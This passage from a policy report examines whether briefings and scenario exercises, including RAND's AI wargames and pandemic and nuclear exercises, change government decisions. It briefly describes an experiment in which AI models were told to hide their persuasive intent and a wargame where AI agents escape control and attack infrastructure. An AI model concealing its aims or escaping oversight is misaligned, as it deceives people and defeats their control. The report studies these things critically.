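Estimates of the danger also depend on how fast people expect AI to progress. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert's estimate was 2 percent if progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid. Someone briefing an official might therefore raise the official's estimate by showing how fast AI is improving, without first winning the argument about extinction. These figures can't show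 whether experts have become more worried since 2022, because the panel and the wording of the question were different then.

### Making a distant risk feel close

Perhaps people need to imagine a catastrophe in their own lives before they will take it seriously. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system built to help them do this. A participant describes their circumstances, and the system writes the opening of a story in which an event disrupts their life. The participant then continues the story for six or seven minutes, accepting or rejecting short suggestions from the system.

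The researchers ran two randomised trials. The first, with 1,007 Americans, was on science funding, and its story was about waiting 14 months for a specialist because of cuts to medical training. The second, with 894 participants, used a story about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted everyday life. Each trial had two comparison groups. One read a story by an expert on the same general issue, and the other used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

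| Effect of writing the personal story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness, compared with reading | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Closeness, compared with unrelated writing | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Policy support, compared with reading | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Policy support, compared with unrelated writing | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

The gain in support for satellite security is substantial, since an effect of 0.54 would move the average person in the comparison group to about the 71st percentile. The results for closeness are less surprising than their size suggests, because one item asked whether participants could imagine how funding cuts might affect them personally, and some of them had just spent six minutes imagining this.

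Ashkinaze and colleagues think that support changed more on satellites than on science funding because people had less settled views about satellites. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, and on that subject the story increased support only among people who knew little about it. This fits the Harvard results. However, the two trials measured support with different questions, so the explanation remains uncertain. Both also relied on answers given immediately afterwards.

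Neither trial asked anyone to imagine the end of humanity, which would be harder to turn into a believable personal story. Even the satellite attack struck one participant as "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Other participants became absorbed in their own predicament and lost sight of the policy. An emotional story can also leave support unchanged. The letters from an imagined future, for example, did no better than a climate report. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* found that they increased empathy for future generations but also seemed to make a good climate outcome look less likely.

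### Fear and something to do about it

That side effect matters because fear appeals, messages that use a threat to change behaviour, work best when people believe they can do something about the threat. On the usual account, listeners first judge whether the danger is serious and could affect them. If so, they judge whether the recommended action would work and whether they could carry it out. People who think they can act tend to address the danger, while those who feel helpless may try to reduce their fear by avoiding the subject or dismissing the messenger.

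This research mostly concerns health, where people can reduce their own risk by stopping smoking or getting vaccinated. No individual can do the same about an engineered pandemic or superintelligence. But a legislator can do more than most people, such as question a minister or sponsor an amendment. Ending a briefing with a request like this gives the listener something feasible to do. The person giving the briefing also has to explain how that step would reduce the danger, which is often the weakest part of the case.

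In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of moving people to act, though not fear appeals as such. In two trials with 14,779 British adults, AI models talked with participants for about seven minutes about a real petition. Compared with a conversation on a neutral topic, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first trial and 19.7 in the second. One of the ten petitions, from the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, concerned the risk of nuclear war.

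In the second trial, presenting facts about the issue was among the most effective ways to change attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, with a gain of 16.2 points. Helping people plan when and how they would act produced a gain of 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the methods produced a gain of 23.7 points. Every method worked, and the differences between them were modest. The researchers told the models to hide their intention to persuade. Campaigners should not copy this, because a lawmaker who discovered it would have good reason to distrust them.

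### Who changes their mind, and who acts

People who haven't heard the case before are the most promising audience, and many of them are highly qualified. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field surveyed 111 people who worked on or studied AI. Sixty-three percent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas like this. However, only a tenth of those invited responded, and worry may lead people to study the subject rather than the reverse. The sceptics who spent 80 hours on the arguments in 2023 also show that familiarity doesn't always produce concern. Still, even a professor of machine learning may be hearing the case for the first time, as most of the parliamentarians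 García Martínez briefed probably were.

People who change their minds easily may also change them back. At Harvard, those who had heard only a little about the subject before the event gained the most confidence in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. An hour with one speaker and a moderator is little reason for that confidence, and Kestin and Soares did not test whether a good talk by an opponent would reduce it.

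A change in belief is also a poor predictor of what people will do. Across the models and methods that Hackenburg and colleagues tried, the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. They compared only 15 conditions in one trial and eight in the other, too few to rule out a moderate relationship. But they found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among people who already did. Signing takes little effort, and the participants were paid volunteers, so the link between belief and a difficult political decision could be different.

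A campaign therefore needs to measure both people's estimates of the risk and their actions. ControlAI could ask lawmakers for their estimates before a briefing and again a month later, then check whether those whose estimates rose were the ones who signed or raised the subject in Parliament. If most of the signatures came from people whose estimates had not changed, the briefings would be mobilising existing sympathisers more than persuading new ones.

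## Scenario exercises: how they run and what participants take away

In a scenario exercise, also called a tabletop exercise or wargame, decision-makers play roles and make decisions in an imagined crisis, whereas in a briefing they mostly listen to someone else's case. Governments have long held such exercises on pandemics and nuclear war, and researchers now run them on advanced AI. Officials who fail to contain a fictional disaster may notice what their own government lacks. Organisers of the AI exercises have published plenty about what participants said but almost nothing about what they did afterwards. The best measurements of effect come from simulations of climate change.

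### From invitation to debrief

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe three recent sessions in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. RAND Europe, a branch of the American research organisation RAND, ran them with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The sessions took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. All three used RAND's "Day After" method, which takes a group through a crisis in stages.

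RAND uses the same method in the United States, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how it finds players. The team first lists current and former officials whose offices deal with AI, then adds people from other national security agencies, people who have shown an interest in AI, and people earlier invitees recommend. It sets a date once it is confident of getting at least ten players. The session takes two hours and requires no preparation, which makes it easier for senior people to accept.

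In Europe, the officials played members of a cabinet. In the first turn, criminals were exploiting FlowGPT, a fictional AI model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a strategic asset. The cabinet also had no reliable way to check what the developer told it about the model's risks. Participants debated whether the attacks were a national crisis, which took time they could have used to respond.

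In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safety constraints and open weights, so anyone could download and run it. The cabinet's influence over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use, because restricting one company would not stop the attacks. Officials discussed how to protect critical infrastructure and whether to share intelligence about the threat only with trusted allies or also with potential adversaries.

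In RAND's American sessions, a facilitator plays the national security adviser, and an expert briefs the players at the start of each turn. Players discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have prepared, then recommend a response to the president. At the end, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to ask what could have prevented it. Notetakers record the discussion, and analysts compare the notes from several sessions before writing a report.

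The European officials came away with a list of things to prepare. They wanted agreed triggers for declaring an AI incident a national crisis, a review of critical systems' exposure, and technical staff who could evaluate a model without relying on its developer. They also wanted specific warnings for the organisations most at risk, international arrangements that could start quickly, and a regular flow of information from developers, which governments could make a condition of public funding. Some of these requests are easy to meet. For example, a minister can usually commission a review of critical systems without a new law.

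### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

RAND's exercises last two hours and cover one crisis, while Intelligence Rising, a game that Shahar Avin of CSER conceived, takes about four hours and covers ten to fourteen years. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, four to twelve players act as political leaders, company heads and their advisers. The teams compete to develop AI in rounds that each represent two years. One of the game's stated purposes is to make radically transformative AI, and its risks, feel more plausible to government and corporate policy teams. RAND, by contrast, says its exercises are meant to find out what governments would need.

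*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) draws on 43 games that three facilitators ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at conferences, and existing groups arranged the other 38. Half of those groups were university courses, student groups or other training courses. Four were AI companies and two were insurers. The paper's list of groups has no category for governments, so any government groups must be among the three listed as "other". The players may include future officials, but the paper does not record how ministers behave.

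The facilitators could see which technologies the teams pursued, what they promised one another and whether they kept those promises. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) quotes their finding that a race generally develops between the technology companies, which emphasise safety when talking to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes took military action against whoever was ahead.

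It is harder to know how far these patterns hold in the real world. The designers deliberately made AI progress fast in the game, which puts pressure on every team. This may distort the results less than it once seemed to, since real progress has outrun most forecasts. A player who neglects safety may also be acting a part, or taking a risk because a game has no real consequences. The facilitators acknowledge their own biases, and they could not observe what players privately believed or what players did at work the following month.

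Surveys could have filled part of this gap. CSER says players complete them before and after the game, and that publications using the results will appear "shortly". *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* also promises a separate study of participants. Neither seems to have come out. At eight players a game, 43 games would have involved more than 300 people, enough for a useful before-and-after survey.

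Even good survey results would have come from an unusual audience. In at least ten games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in another fifteen most were training to do so. At the Harvard talk on AI risk, people who already knew the subject well changed their estimates least. If the same is true of games, the players of Intelligence Rising have often been the people least likely to change their views.

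### RAND's Day After series

RAND's American series, Infinite Potential, presents crises set 12 to 18 months in the future that involve advanced AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which RAND loosely describes as AI that matches people at every intellectual task. Besides the Robot Insurgency report, the series includes Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, and Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. Another scenario is called Cyber Surprise. Rich Girven of RAND has said the team will eventually combine the lessons of the whole series.

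| Scenario | Sessions | Participants | Imagined crisis | What participants wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | 50 | AI agents escape control and attack infrastructure | Fast analysis of AI attacks, tougher infrastructure, a response plan |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | 60–96, at the usual session size | China starts a $200 billion AGI programme, then an American company says it has AGI | Better knowledge of AI progress, a framework for working with companies |
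| Viral Uplift | 10 | 119 | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic | Biological surveillance and early warning |

Of the 50 participants in Robot Insurgency, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Eleven of the officials took part in a single session, and in another session nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. RAND wanted a broad mix because nobody knows which kind of expertise such a crisis would require. But this means the phrase "participants in all exercises" can include a group with only one former official.

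The number of participants also overstates the amount of evidence. People in the same session hear the same arguments and influence one another, so twelve of them do not provide twelve independent opinions. A standard correction is

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

Here n is the total number of participants, m is the number in each session, and ρ measures how much more alike opinions are within a session than between sessions, from 0 (no more alike) to 1 (identical within a session). RAND does not report ρ. If it were 0.2, the 119 participants in Viral Uplift would provide about as much information as 37 people interviewed separately, and the 50 in Robot Insurgency about as much as 15.

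### Why a list of priorities is not an effect

A list drawn up at the end of the session cannot show whether the exercise changed anyone's opinion, even if all 119 participants had sincerely agreed that the United States needs better biological surveillance. RAND invited people partly because they already worked on related subjects, and many may have arrived with that view.

It is also weak evidence of what participants will do next. In the exercise, a participant can shut down a data centre without facing a lawsuit or a treasury official. Back at work, the same person may not control the relevant budget. A published list of priorities therefore records what a fictional cabinet agreed on, and a real cabinet would still be far from a decision.

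Organisers sometimes offer a participant's praise as evidence that an exercise worked. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, held an exercise on a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Its paper *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes an attendee who said that the government had "no plan, no manual" for such events and that workshops like this one were valuable. The attendee may well be right about the missing plan, but participants can value a workshop and still do nothing about the problem afterwards.

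RAND uses the sessions as group interviews to find out what officials would want to know in an emergency, which is a reasonable way to study a crisis that has not happened. It does not claim in its reports that the sessions changed anyone's decisions. Campaigners who cite such a report as proof that exercises lead governments to act are mistaken.

A 2026 exercise for the US Army was much more closely connected to a decision. Fourteen executives suggested how to handle a hypothetical conflict, and officers and officials questioned them. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Army then planned to buy some of the AI tools suggested in the exercise and test them in two cyber defence units, using money it had already set aside for rapid purchases. An independent organisation designed and ran the exercise, but its client was the Army, which could act on the results with its own money. A think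 tank that invites officials from five departments usually has no such client. The Army might also have bought similar tools anyway, and a panel of industry executives is likely to suggest buying something.

### Climate simulations

Researchers have measured the effects of climate exercises on thousands of people. In World Climate, participants play delegates at United Nations talks and negotiate emissions cuts. A computer model called C-ROADS then calculates how much the planet would warm under their agreement. First offers usually fall short, so the delegates have to negotiate again.

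*Is the key to sparking climate action a game?* (2018) reports that, of more than 2,000 participants in eight countries, 81 percent were more motivated to combat climate change after the game. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, a group more inclined to doubt climate science, gained as much as others, which is encouraging for anyone who briefs politicians from several parties.

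Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018) found that participants whose sense of urgency rose also tended to report a stronger intention to act and a greater wish to learn more. Participants also learned more about the climate, but their gains in knowledge had no such association. Similarly, Hackenburg and colleagues found that presenting facts was the least effective way to get petition signatures. However, the link between urgency and intention is only a correlation between answers on the same questionnaire. Someone who leaves a session in an enthusiastic mood will probably give higher answers to both questions.

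Later research used En-ROADS, a simulator that shows how policies such as a carbon price would affect warming. In one version, the Climate Action Simulation, participants again play roles. Rooney-Varga, Coleman and colleagues (2025) studied more than 1,200 participants, noting that little was known about whether the gains from such simulations last or lead to action. According to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), many of them reported months later that the simulation had led them to take climate actions. This follow-up is better than anything available for the AI exercises, but it relies on participants' own accounts of why they acted, and Climate Interactive develops the simulator.

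The sample closest to the policymakers in question came from 37 En-ROADS sessions with 949 decision-makers, including members of Congress, mayors, diplomats and senior executives, according to Climate Interactive's *New Research* (2026). Participants knew more about effective climate policies afterwards and felt more able to act on the problem. In follow-up interviews, most said they had taken or were planning some action, such as cutting their own emissions, setting an internal carbon price at their company or pressing for a change in policy.

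Only about 32 percent of participants, roughly 300 people, completed both surveys, according to the MIT Sloan School of Management. If those who skipped a survey gained nothing, the average gain across all participants would be about a third of the reported one. They may have gained just as much and been too busy to respond, but people who found the session useful had more reason to fill in the second survey.

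None of these studies randomly assigned people to a simulation or a lecture. Most participants in the En-ROADS sessions said the simulator was better than more passive ways of learning.

People interviewed about World Climate found it more engaging than traditional lectures, according to the MIT Sloan Sustainability Initiative. That does not mean it is more persuasive. The Harvard audience raised its estimates of AI risk after an hour of talk and questions, without any role-play. A fair comparison would give half the participants a good lecture with the same content and survey everyone again some months later.

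The climate results also depend on a simulation model, and AI exercises have no equivalent. World Climate participants told interviewers that the C-ROADS model, which calculates warming from established physics, was important to their understanding. In an AI exercise, the facilitator or the script has to decide whether a fictional cabinet's policy would contain a rogue AI, so players have less reason to accept the outcome as a lesson about the world.

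### Conclusions built into the scenario

Critics can reasonably suspect that an exercise's findings reflect its designers' choices. In the FlowGPT scenario, the government had no trustworthy way to assess the model, and officials concluded that governments need independent technical capacity. The UK AI Security Institute, which helped organise the sessions, exists largely to provide that capacity. In Robot Insurgency, the designers hid the attacker's identity during the first turn, and a main finding was that governments need to be able to identify attackers quickly.

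The choice of crisis matters even more. Smith and colleagues write that they "chose to lean into" the loss of control over AI because the potential harm is so large, although it is unclear how it would come about. In the second turn, players learn that AI agents have escaped, so they can debate how to respond but not whether such an escape is likely. The work's funders include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both prominent supporters of research on AI risk, though RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings.

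The same objection can be made to other organisers' exercises. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise studied the institute's own research on AI risks before the simulated crisis began. In July 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran a game for members of two House committees. An AI agent played Beijing and attacked American transport networks during a crisis over Taiwan. CSIS's *Red Kraken* concludes that Congress should fund more such games and use them to test draft laws with think tanks "like CSIS".

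The designers can reasonably reply that every exercise has to assume something. A fire drill can reveal a locked door even if a fire is unlikely. Similarly, after the FlowGPT exercise, an official can check whether the ministry has a list of exposed systems. If it doesn't, the gap is real, however improbable the scenario was. Such findings deserve more weight than a participant's new sense that AI is dangerous, because someone can verify them outside the exercise.

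Players also raise issues that the script doesn't require them to discuss. Two of the Robot Insurgency groups chose to discuss how the public would react, including what people might do to protect themselves. When groups considered fitting shutdown switches to robots and other connected products, some participants worried about security and civil rights. RAND published these concerns along with the proposals.

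A game with fewer rules gives players more freedom but also gives the facilitator more power. In the first version of Intelligence Rising, players could attempt almost anything, and an expert facilitator decided what happened. The designers later wrote rules for research, resources and random events, which made the games more consistent. These rules still reflect the designers' views about AI, but sceptics can read them and object.

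One remedy is to let a sceptic help write the scenario. Another is to end some sessions in a false alarm and have players account for the cost of their emergency measures. If officials still wanted the same preparations after an expensive shutdown that proved unnecessary, their recommendation would be more convincing.

### Whether players learn to race

An exercise could also work against a campaigner who is worried about superintelligence. Officials who spend an afternoon defending their country against a rival may decide that the country should develop AI faster, with less attention to safety.

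Two Moonshots shows why this is a concern. Its players learned that China aimed to reach AGI within twelve months. They often advocated more capital investment and looser energy regulation, and identified ways to give American AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, which would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures.

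But the players drew different conclusions. Predd and colleagues report that those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. The exercise may therefore have brought out opinions people already held, and without a survey beforehand, nobody can tell how many players changed their minds.

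Robot Insurgency shows that exercises on AI do not inevitably encourage rivalry. Players who thought China had launched the cyberattack treated it as an act of war and considered moving first in the Taiwan Strait. If they thought a rogue AI was to blame, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. But the contrast also strengthens the suspicion about designers, since the choice of culprit largely determined whether players treated China as an enemy or a partner.

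Players of Intelligence Rising compete, often neglect safety and sometimes go to war, which gives the facilitators a vivid example to discuss with them. Players could plausibly learn from a race that ends badly that racing is dangerous, but they might equally conclude that the other side cannot be trusted and that their mistake was to start too late. The unpublished surveys might have shown which lesson was more common.

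Exercises are also only one influence among many. Defense One's (2026) report on the CSIS game quotes Representative Michael McCaul as saying that China is "three to five months behind us", which he considered not very long. A legislator who believes this has a reason to hurry. But McCaul probably did not get the idea from the game, since he mentioned the extensive briefings his committee had already received on the latest AI models.

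Organisers could test for this effect by randomly assigning each session one of two versions of a scenario, one in which a rival's progress causes the crisis and one in which an accident does. Afterwards, every player would say privately whether their government should accept a limit on its own AI development if its main rival accepted the same one.

RAND ran twenty sessions across the three American scenarios. Twenty sessions of twelve players, split evenly between two versions, would put 120 people in each, equivalent to about 37 independent opinions if ρ is again 0.2. By the sample-size formula used for ControlAI's briefings, that is enough to detect only a large difference, such as 35 percent agreement in one version and 67 percent in the other. Asking players the same question both before and after the session would allow a smaller difference to be detected.

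## Whether pandemic and nuclear exercises changed government decisions

Organisers of AI exercises rarely report what officials did afterwards. Exercises on pandemics and nuclear war are older and better documented, and in Britain a public inquiry has used its legal powers to find out what became of several of them. Researchers can therefore trace a recommendation from the exercise to the people who could act on it. The evidence still consists of case histories, and where governments did act, an attack, an epidemic or an existing policy usually gave them another reason to do so.

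### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

On 22 and 23 June 2001, a group of mostly former senior officials met at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, to play the National Security Council during a simulated covert smallpox attack on the United States. Their three meetings covered two weeks of fictional time, according to the Center for Health Security's *Dark Winter*. The fictional attackers had infected 3,000 people, and the organisers used the players' decisions to shape the next stage of the story. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* reports that the twelve players ran short of vaccine and hospital capacity, that federal and state authorities clashed, and that leaders knew little about what a biological attack would do.

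Five months after the Dark Winter exercise, the US government ordered 155 million doses of new smallpox vaccine, which together with its other supplies would cover the whole population. In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced a programme to vaccinate soldiers and health workers before any attack. Dark Winter's players had run out of vaccine, but that alone does not show that the exercise led to either decision.

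However, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had already ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine in September 2000, nine months before the exercise. The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) records that the government's vaccine advisers issued recommendations on how to respond to a terrorist smallpox attack in June 2001, the month of Dark Winter. They can hardly have written them in response to an exercise that same month. The advisers judged the risk of an attack too low to justify vaccinating people in advance.

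The attacks of 11 September 2001 followed, as did the anthrax letters, which killed five people that autumn. The CDC vaccinated twenty ten-person response teams against smallpox and published a national response plan on 21 November. The Institute of Medicine attributes the agency's change of approach to the events of 2001. By the autumn of 2002, the government also suspected that Iraq, which it was preparing to invade, had stocks of the virus.

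When asked about Dark Winter's influence, Lewis Libby, chief of staff to Vice President Dick Cheney, told the Washington Post that it was "a dramatic briefing" but that "we were well on this road already" (quoted in Scahill, *Germ Boys and Yes Men*). Libby had a reason to play down the exercise, because no government wants to look as if a game had frightened it into a policy. But the order of September 2000 supports his account.

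People who knew the exercise well also drew opposite conclusions from it. Cheney reportedly wanted widespread vaccination before any attack. Jerome Hauer, a health official who had played in Dark Winter, argued against this because he thought vaccinating the whole country was riskier than the threat. The vaccine has dangerous and occasionally fatal side effects, and the advisory committee had recommended it for no more than 20,000 people. Running short of vaccine in the exercise was a good reason to buy more, but it didn't show whether people should be vaccinated before an outbreak.

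The Institute of Medicine found little information about how the most senior officials reached their decision, so outsiders can't tell whether the briefing was decisive for Cheney. It may have given people who were already worried a vivid story to tell after the real attacks had made others willing to listen. The programme did badly. Its first stage reached about 40,000 civilian health workers, against a target of about half a million. Many doctors and nurses suspected that the policy had more to do with the coming war than with medicine.

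### Exercise Cygnus and its 22 lessons

Britain's best-known pandemic exercise is famous because it led to so little. The main source is *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. Its chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, could compel people to hand over documents and testify, so her account is much more reliable than the organisers' reports on which most histories of exercises depend.

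Exercise Cygnus lasted three days in October 2016 and involved more than 950 people from thirteen government departments, the health service, the devolved nations and elsewhere. It centred on four mock meetings of COBR, the government's crisis centre. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would affect up to half the population and cause 200,000 to 400,000 additional deaths. The organisers drew 22 detailed lessons and concluded that Britain's plans and capability were "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic".

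| Date | What happened next |
|---|---|
| February 2017 | Theresa May, the prime minister, discusses pandemic flu with a committee of ministers. They agree to consider keeping non-essential workers at home, planning for several kinds of pandemic and more radical ways to limit transmission |
| March–April 2017 | Officials set up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board. Its work plan leaves out all three ideas |
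| August 2017 | The head of the civil contingencies secretariat warns that the health department has not committed enough resources |
| April 2018 | Two ministers promise a further update in early 2019, a year after the original deadline for finishing the work |
| November 2018 – November 2019 | The board does not meet |
| June 2020 | 14 of the 22 lessons remain incomplete |

Cygnus got much of the response that organisers hope for. Within four months the prime minister chaired a discussion of its findings, and the government created a board to act on them and gave it a deadline. But the ministers' committee never met again after that February meeting, where, Hallett notes, nobody mentioned the main conclusion, that the country could not cope. The board also helped to convince Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, that the problem was already being fixed. He told the inquiry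 that he found the board's existence reassuring.

Officials mostly blamed Operation Yellowhammer, the preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which took staff away from pandemic work. Hallett accepts that it caused delay but thinks the board would have missed its deadline anyway. Some ministers argued that Yellowhammer had helped, because it left the government with about 15,000 extra staff and larger stocks of critical medicines. This is a fair point about Britain's readiness, but those gains came from preparing for a different emergency, so they are not evidence that Cygnus worked.

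Hallett identifies other reasons for the inaction. Responsibility was spread across so many bodies that nobody was clearly accountable. Officials moved on and took their knowledge with them. The findings did not reach many of the people who needed them, and councils that did not know about a recommendation could not object when the government ignored it. Only 8 of 42 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency services in each area, took part. The Local Government Association obtained the report only in 2020, through another organisation's legal action.

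Scotland had 8 of the 22 recommendations outstanding when Covid-19 arrived, while the UK had 14 outstanding in June 2020. The two counts may use different standards, and Scotland's board also stopped meeting for seven months. Still, the two governments took part in the same exercise and completed very different shares of the recommendations, which suggests that the exercise itself did not determine how many they completed.

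Completing all 22 lessons would not have prepared Britain for Covid-19 either. The exercise's scenario began in week seven of the pandemic, so players never had to try to stop the virus from spreading, and no British exercise before 2020 covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or a lockdown. An exercise can draw attention away from crises its designers did not imagine. Hallett therefore wants outside experts to challenge the design of future exercises.

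### Exercise Alice and the Ebola exercise

Two smaller exercises are more useful to compare, because they took place within a year of each other and concerned similar problems. In March 2015, during the West African Ebola epidemic, English hospitals and health agencies tested how they would handle several Ebola patients at once. The four designated centres were confident that they could treat one patient but raised serious concerns about treating more. Soon afterwards, the health service created a programme for dangerous infectious diseases and opened four new two-bed treatment centres for airborne ones.

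In February 2016, Exercise Alice simulated an outbreak in England of MERS, a deadly coronavirus. In the scenario, the outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases with about 650 contacts. Participants discussed quarantine and asked how South Korea had handled a real outbreak the year before. They agreed on twelve actions, including a plan for expanding testing, a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation, and a briefing paper on South Korea.

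The Department of Health was responsible for assigning these actions but never did. Some were partly done, but nobody wrote the briefing paper, which would probably have taken one official a few weeks. Four years later South Korea detected Covid-19 early and quickly isolated carriers, while Britain had to build mass testing from nothing. The department later admitted that it would have benefited from understanding the Asian response sooner.

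Only the Ebola exercise had an owner, but this may not fully explain why it worked and Alice failed. An epidemic also added to the pressure to act on the Ebola exercise, and the official who explained the new programme to the inquiry did not name the exercise as the reason for it. He said the programme's main purpose was to deal with the continuing threat of airborne diseases such as MERS and avian influenza. The request was also modest. Eight beds are a normal purchase for a health service, whereas a national system for testing and quarantine would have needed money and agreement from several departments.

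### Crimson Contagion

The United States ran its own large exercise, Crimson Contagion, shortly before the pandemic. The health department led it from January to August 2019, with 19 federal departments and agencies and twelve states taking part. In the scenario, a new influenza virus from China infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000. *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded* (New York Times, 2020) described an unpublished draft government report from October 2019. According to the draft, agencies had been unsure who was in charge, money was short, and the country could not make enough protective equipment or medicines.

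Crimson Contagion is a weaker example of an ignored warning than Cygnus, though critics cite both. Officials had more than three years to act on Cygnus before Covid-19, but only about five months after Crimson Contagion ended. Even under the timetable Hallett has since proposed, which allows six months for an action plan, the plan would have been due in mid-February 2020, and no government could have rebuilt its medical supply industry by then.

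The White House denied that it had been idle, citing an executive order on influenza vaccines that President Donald Trump signed in September 2019. The order was signed a month after the exercise but had probably been in preparation for longer, and it dealt more with vaccine production than with the confusion over who was in charge. Clearing up that confusion would have cost little, so the failure to do it is harder to excuse.

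### What Exercise Pegasus has led to

Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, was partly an attempt to do better than Cygnus and followed from Hallett's recommendation of regular national exercises. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes it as "Tier 1", meaning ministers take part and COBR is activated, and as the first exercise of its kind in nearly a decade. Every government department took part, over three main days in September and October, according to UK Parliament's *Pandemic Preparedness* (2025). In a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), a minister told the House of Lords that each phase had mobilised 6,000 professionals and that 2,000 members of the public had contributed through surveys and focus groups.

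The clearest result so far is in the pandemic strategy of March 2026. The UK government (2026) writes that Pegasus showed that decision-making roles and guidance needed to be clearer, especially for local bodies. The Cabinet Office is to publish what it expects of the department that leads in an emergency. Officials tested a draft response plan for respiratory diseases in the exercise and are revising it based on the results. The health department is to adapt the plan for four other routes of transmission, such as insects and contaminated food. Unlike the commitments from Exercise Alice, these name the department responsible.

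Pegasus influenced what went into the strategy, but the government had already promised one in its response to Hallett's report. The strategy is backed by about £1 billion for health protection from a spending review that the Treasury completed in June 2025, three months before Pegasus began, so the pandemic and the inquiry are a likelier reason for the funding than the exercise.

It is too early to say whether officials will carry out the rest. Most of the strategy's actions are due by 2030, and there will be an election before then. Lord Scriven, a Liberal Democrat, told the Lords that local resilience forums now understood their roles better but had no money to keep the staff they had trained for Pegasus. The minister mentioned £460 million for health and a pilot scheme, but did not promise the forums the multi-year funding he asked for. Baroness Finn, a Conservative, pointed out that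 participants had weeks of rest between sessions, while a real pandemic would exhaust them.

Hallett wants governments to publish a report within three months of an exercise, and within six months an action plan that says who will take each step. Live participation in Pegasus ended on 5 November 2025, so on a strict reading the report was due in February 2026. The government decided instead to publish a single report after a fourth phase, on recovery, planned for 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Disease Control*, 2025). The UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy* gives winter 2026 as the publication date. By early December 2026, more than a year after live participation ended, the report does not seem to have appeared.

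There is more outside scrutiny than there was after Cygnus. The government publishes a dashboard, linked from the Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025), that tracks how it is carrying out the inquiry's recommendations, including Hallett's proposals on exercises. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November, concludes that the government "appears complacent and the UK is underprepared". That verdict covers every kind of emergency, including cyberattacks and war, so it is not a judgement on Pegasus. But it suggests that holding the largest pandemic exercise in British history has not persuaded the committee that the country is prepared.

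### Proud Prophet, The Day After and Reagan

The most dramatic claims are about nuclear war, which is also the closest of these subjects to existential risk. In June 1983 the Pentagon ran a secret wargame called Proud Prophet. According to *The Second Nuclear Age* (2012) by Paul Bracken, a strategist who took part, the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the country's most senior military officer secretly played in it. In the game, limited nuclear strikes led to an all-out exchange that killed half a billion people. Afterwards the administration stopped talking about fighting a limited nuclear war.

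Documents confirm that the Reagan administration had a strategy for a long nuclear war that it could later drop. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War* recounts that Weinberger signed secret guidance in March 1982 that endorsed the idea of a long nuclear conflict. In May President Ronald Reagan signed a directive to develop "a capability to sustain protracted nuclear conflict". If Weinberger, the defence secretary, then watched his own strategy lead to the world's destruction in a game, it very likely made an impression on him.

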